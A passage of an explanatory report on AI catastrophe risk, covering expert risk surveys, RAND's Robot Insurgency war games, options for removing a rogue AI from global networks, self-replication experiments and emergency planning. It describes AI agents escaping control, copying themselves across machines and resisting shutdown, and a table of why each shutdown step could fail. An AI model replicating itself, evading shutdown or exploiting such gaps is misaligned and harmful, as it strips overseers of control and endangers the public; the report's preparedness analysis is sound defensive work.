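| Dangerous capabilities | AI that could cause mass harm through hacking, deception, weapons or copying itself, whether by misuse or accident | 21.5% (95% interval 16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
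| Misalignment | AI that acts against human goals or values | About 17% | 9% |

Weapons and cyberattacks were also the most common choice when all the experts named their three greatest concerns, with 26.8% choosing them.

The threshold for catastrophe in these figures was far below extinction. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people (about 0.012% of humanity) or cost more than $100 billion, and there were similar thresholds for harm to infrastructure, the environment, democracy and privacy. One example of catastrophic infrastructure damage was "multiple countries without power". Taken literally, this might include the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which lasted less than a day.

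One anonymous participant's comments show how much the threshold matters. This expert argued that cyberattacks already do catastrophic damage every year, but gave the threshold as $20 billion rather than $100 billion. They compared future attacks to earthquakes, which people can't prevent but can prepare for, and thought the attacks would be "likely recoverable if we prepare". This is only one opinion, but it shows that someone can expect catastrophic cyberattacks and still expect civilisation to recover.

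Forecasting tournaments give much lower probabilities, partly because they use a stricter definition. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030 for an AI catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked about human extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was about 3% among specialists and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

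Neither specialists nor superforecasters have a record of predicting extinctions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Superforecasters may know less about AI and give too much weight to the past. The tournament took place before AI models could break into companies without help. Its questions covered AI as a whole, so its results don't show how much of the risk comes from hacking.

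### What a combined category hides

The Delphi study's 21% can't be divided between cyberattacks and weapons either. Suppose one expert thinks there's a 20% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack and a 1% chance of a catastrophe from weapons, while another believes the reverse. If the two kinds of disaster couldn't both happen, each expert would answer 21%, even though only one of them thinks hacking is a serious danger.

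Combining cyberattacks with weapons is especially misleading about extinction, because the two probably reach the threshold in different ways. A cyberattack could do $100 billion of damage while killing few people. A biological or nuclear attack is much more likely to kill millions. A reader of the combined figure might imagine an event as likely as an expensive cyberattack and as deadly as a nuclear war. Saeri and colleagues recognise that their broad categories may hide important differences, but asking about more categories would have made an already long survey too demanding.

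The weapons and cyberattacks category also mostly leaves out rogue AI, since it covers people who use AI as a tool. An AI breaking into the world's computers for its own reasons would fit better under dangerous capabilities or misalignment, but those categories include deception, self-copying and much else besides hacking. The three figures can't be added, because the categories overlap and one disaster might belong in all of them.

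RAND's broader work on catastrophes has a similar limitation. In an assessment for the US government, RAND (2024) examined AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, but did not treat cyberattacks as a separate hazard. It found that the overall risk of a global catastrophe had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon co-wrote this assessment and later worked on the extinction study, so the two aren't fully independent.

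A more useful survey would ask separately about a cyberattack that kills at least 10% of humanity through the loss of essential services, one that starts a nuclear war, and one that helps an AI take permanent control. Each calls for different precautions. Spare transformers and practice at restarting the grid would help if essential services failed, but they wouldn't stop a false missile warning from starting a nuclear war. Better warning systems might, though they would do nothing about an AI that quietly kept control of the world's data centres.

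## War games and plans for removing an AI from the world's networks

Recovering from a huge cyberattack would be much easier if people could first get rid of the attacker. Police can arrest a criminal gang, but it is less clear what anyone could do about an AI running on thousands of computers in dozens of countries.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

In 2025 RAND had officials and analysts practise responding to such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each game lasted two hours and required no preparation from the players.

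The four groups had 11 to 14 players each, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth game had government experience, but 11 of the 12 players in the third were analysts, most of them junior.

At the start of the game, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn takes place a week later, after investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, so nobody knows their goals.

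In the first turn, every group argued about who was responsible, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to quickly deter or block Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so wrongly blaming China could start a conflict with the country whose help it most needs.

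Players thought some steps were worth taking whoever was responsible for the attack. They wanted to strengthen the defences of essential services and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. All four groups also wanted to shut down some equipment before the attack reached it. But they didn't know which equipment was most at risk, whether the government could organise a shutdown, or how much harm a shutdown would do, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors.

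After the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI, but nobody was sure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two games where players discussed the public's role, they disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some thought the threat was serious enough to justify this, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

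The players' main requests were for things the government would need beforehand:

- a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly and trace an attack to its source, probably with help from AI companies
- backup systems for essential services, including finance, food and health care
- a detailed plan for finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down

They also wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 might provide one. One group pointed out that by the second turn the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need another way to communicate with anyone.

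### What a two-hour game can show

The games are good evidence of what officials would want to know first and which answers they don't have. All four groups wanted to shut down selected equipment but none knew how, which is a real gap even if the scenario is unlikely.

But the games are not evidence of how likely the scenario is, because RAND's researchers assumed that the AI had spread everywhere. Many players thought it "might be nearly impossible to respond effectively" to a rogue AI, but Smith and colleagues attribute this to how far the AI had spread in the scenario. If it had reached only 200 data centres, the players might have been much more hopeful.

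The games also cannot show which response works best. RAND wrote the second turn in advance, so a group that had disconnected every American data centre in the first turn would still have faced an AI spreading worldwide a week later. RAND plans further runs in which players might have better tools for tracing attacks or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four would give better evidence of which preparations help.

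The scenario also stops early, at a disruption that kills 26 people, and the games never reach a famine or a long blackout. They are mainly about whether governments could end an attack in its first days.

### Exploding nuclear weapons in space

Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction and helped write the report on the games, also examined what the United States could do if everything else failed. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three responses that might work worldwide and that the country might carry out alone at short notice. It excludes more local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

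The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that electromagnetic pulses damage the computers the AI runs on. A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets a weak pulse. The pulse exceeds 75% of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering it with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

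15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

Even then, many of the computers might survive. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse inside about tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. Nobody can find out how well the attack would work without carrying it out. The power grid is easier to damage, because long lines pick up more of the pulse. Cutting off the AI's electricity might still stop it, but hospitals like Eastvale would lose power too.

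Vermeer argues that the attack makes sense only if it would hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to keep fighting it. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, people might destroy their own grid and communications and still face the AI. The attack would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. A nuclear war could kill billions of people, so this response to the AI could easily be worse than the cyberattack.

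### Switching off the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it: getting the largest network companies to stop directing traffic, disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points.

The naming system looks like the easiest to switch off, because twelve organisations run its 13 central servers and nine of them are based in the United States. But these servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers keep their own records of the addresses, so most name searches would keep working for about a day. Vermeer doubts that losing the naming system would stop a capable AI. Most of the largest network companies are probably outside the United States, so the government would need control of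 many foreign businesses at almost the same time.

Physical disconnection would be more reliable if people could cut every connection. The world has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private connections between large companies. Vermeer thinks that cutting all of these quickly enough would be impossible, though disabling the busiest ones could disrupt most traffic.

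A simple calculation shows why having many routes makes such a difference. Suppose that people trying to separate two regions have a 90% chance of cutting each route, and that the attempts are independent. They would cut all of 10 routes with a probability of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%,

but all of 50 routes with a probability of only about 0.5%.

The redundancy that lets the internet survive a broken cable or a storm also makes it hard to switch off when a rogue AI is using it. A partial shutdown might still help by slowing connections, so that the AI takes longer to copy itself. Copying a 60-gigabyte AI takes 8 minutes at one gigabit per second, but about 13 hours at 10 megabits per second. Slower connections would hardly affect short messages between existing copies.

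Shutting down the internet could do enormous harm, since payments, deliveries, public safety and many industrial control systems rely on it. Kashmir got through months without the internet, but its suppliers were still online. Even after a complete shutdown, engineers would still have to remove the AI from every computer it had already reached, and they couldn't use the internet to coordinate the work.

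Local disconnection seems more promising than a global shutdown. A water company that can run for a month without outside connections can cut itself off without waiting for anyone to stop traffic in Frankfurt or São Paulo. This kind of resilience reduces the need for a global shutdown, while extra cables only make a shutdown harder to carry out. If all of a country's essential services can disconnect separately, the country could keep the internet running for everyone else.

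### Using one AI against another

The third option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds. One would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

People have tried something like this before, with a much simpler program. In August 2003, somebody released a worm called Welchia, which tried to remove another worm, Blaster, and install the patch that would keep it out. But Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself.

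A modern version would need strong hacking skills and the freedom to adapt, which could make it dangerous too. If its makers restrict it heavily, it may lose to an unrestricted opponent, but if they don't, they may end up with two rogue AIs. An emergency off switch would help, but the rogue AI might find it and use it to shut down the AI sent to remove it.

Defenders would have a large advantage because they could run their AI openly in whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from many scattered machines whose owners were trying to remove it. Vermeer therefore considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls it highly speculative.

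Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is a reliable solution, even in combination, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore extremely important. His findings give reason for pessimism about acting alone at the last minute. They are weaker evidence about what many countries could do together with a plan made years earlier, because he excluded such efforts from his analysis. He thinks planning beforehand could allow faster and less destructive local responses.

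### Whether an AI could keep copying itself

All three responses are for an AI that has already spread around the world. In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an argument about what might happen if AI systems copied themselves and bought or stole the computing power they needed. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument.

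*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) compares two early studies from 2025. Pan and colleagues found weak evidence that models could replicate on their own, while Black and colleagues found weak evidence that they couldn't. Neither study showed an AI replicating over a long period while it also had to get resources and avoid detection. According to the review, there is a substantial gap between doing the separate tasks and replicating in realistic conditions.

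Later tests combined more of the tasks. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) copied itself across four test machines on three continents. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that a model small enough to run on a single graphics chip could sustain a worm on an isolated network, although its individual attempts to break in often failed. The researchers had given the targets known weaknesses, so these tests are stronger evidence that an AI can copy itself than that it could keep ahead of people trying to remove it.

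Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, he thought this could cause billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI became more powerful without safeguards. Damage in the billions would be comparable to that of the NotPetya attack and far below a global catastrophe.

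The next month, Anthropic published experiments on models with up to 30 billion parameters. The models could do many of the tasks that replication requires, and they replicated across a simplified test network, but they struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought such models might be able to do it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the announcement. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought that the possibility was worth considering but that nobody yet knew how likely it was.

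### Chips, electricity and repairs

Hardware limits where an AI can run. The memory needed to hold a model is roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Engineers can compress it to about half a byte per parameter, or 15 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. That fits on a good gaming computer, but not on most phones. A model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, which would take 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

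For now, an AI small enough to run in a great many places is probably not among the most capable. A small model on a million home computers might be very hard to remove, but much worse at planning than the best models. A large one would mostly have to stay in data centres, where owners are more likely to notice someone else using their expensive chips. This limit gets weaker every year as small models improve, so Ricón's doubts about an AGI running on ordinary computers are less reassuring now.

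Every copy of the AI also needs electricity, so an AI that caused a long blackout would endanger itself. People could cut the power on purpose, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that American officials couldn't legally do this quickly. They treat cutting the power as the last of six steps, each of which could fail.

| Step | Who would have to act | Why it might not work |
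|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The AI's developer or the company using it | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Switch off the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's hardware |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
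| Order companies to cut its network connections | Many private network companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cut its electricity | The power company, grid operator or government | It has backup power, or the AI also runs abroad |

In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. Officials might also struggle to find the building where an AI is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an AI could run at many more sites than could have trained it, including small ones that attract little attention.

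Colgan and colleagues mainly consider a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that officials can identify. In a true emergency, a government would probably ignore many of the legal obstacles. The physical problems would remain, and cutting the power wouldn't help if the AI could move to other computers faster than people could find it. OpenAI needed ten days to shut down its rogue research models, even on its own computers.

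The need for repairs would limit an AI more slowly. Without human maintainers, it would lose its hardware as fans, drives and power supplies failed. If 9% of its machines broke each year without being replaced, half would be left after a little over seven years and about 15% after twenty. That rules out permanent control by an AI without robots or human helpers, and RAND's extinction study lists surviving without maintainers among the four capabilities an AI would need. But seven years is more than enough time for an AI to do terrible damage or hire people to make the repairs.

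### Preparing for an emergency

Finding a rogue AI early matters because it can multiply like a computer worm. If it started on 10 computers and that number doubled every day, it would be on 320 after 5 days, few enough for a team of engineers to disconnect by hand. After 12 days, which is how long OpenAI took to suspect its own models of the Hugging Face attack, it would be on about 41,000.

Governments weren't ready to respond this quickly in mid-2025. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on which warning signs matter most and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on AI companies' own tests and monitoring, with limited checks by outsiders. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone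 notices.

It recommends that governments and AI developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that governments consider making companies report serious incidents. Developers should also decide beforehand who will escalate a problem, prepare containment measures, and practise using them. Some of this may be under way. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions contingency plans and runaway-AI scenarios at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. But a company's plan covers only the computers the company controls, so it can't replace a plan for the power grid or the phone network.

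*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published a year after that RAND report, makes a broader case for resilience. Jackson expects frequent accidents when people connect AI agents to complicated systems, much as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex technology. Most of the accidents Jackson expects would be far smaller than a global catastrophe. But many of the measures he recommends would also help against a rogue AI, and governments and companies might pay for them even if they thought an AI takeover was very unlikely.

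He argues that these measures can give a country or company an advantage over its competitors. Suppose one country gets advanced AI first and gains $100 billion a year from it, but loses $90 billion a year to accidents and attacks. A rival starts three years later with the same benefits and 5% lower losses, or $85.5 billion. The leader nets $10 billion a year and the rival nets $14.5 billion, so the rival's total catches up less than ten years after the leader started.

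Jackson compares AI incidents to fires and wants firebreaks to stop them spreading. Companies could limit how quickly an AI agent can act and which systems it can reach. Infrastructure operators could keep alternative communications and ways to run equipment without AI. Data centre operators could develop ways to switch off one customer's AI without shutting down everyone else's. This is difficult now because they can't easily tell which customer's system is causing trouble. Officials would then have something like the selective shutdown that players in the Robot Insurgency games kept asking for.

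One obstacle is that a company's protection depends partly on other companies' precautions. If Eastvale spends money on separating its networks but its laboratory supplier doesn't, the hospital may still stop receiving test results. Jackson notes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts worried that businesses would underinvest in security for this reason. Cooperation between businesses, or leadership from government, could help. For instance, all the hospitals and utilities in a region could disconnect for the same weekend drill. Before the drill, Eastvale would need to decide who is allowed to disconnect its networks at night, and how that person will reach the water company once the phones stop working.
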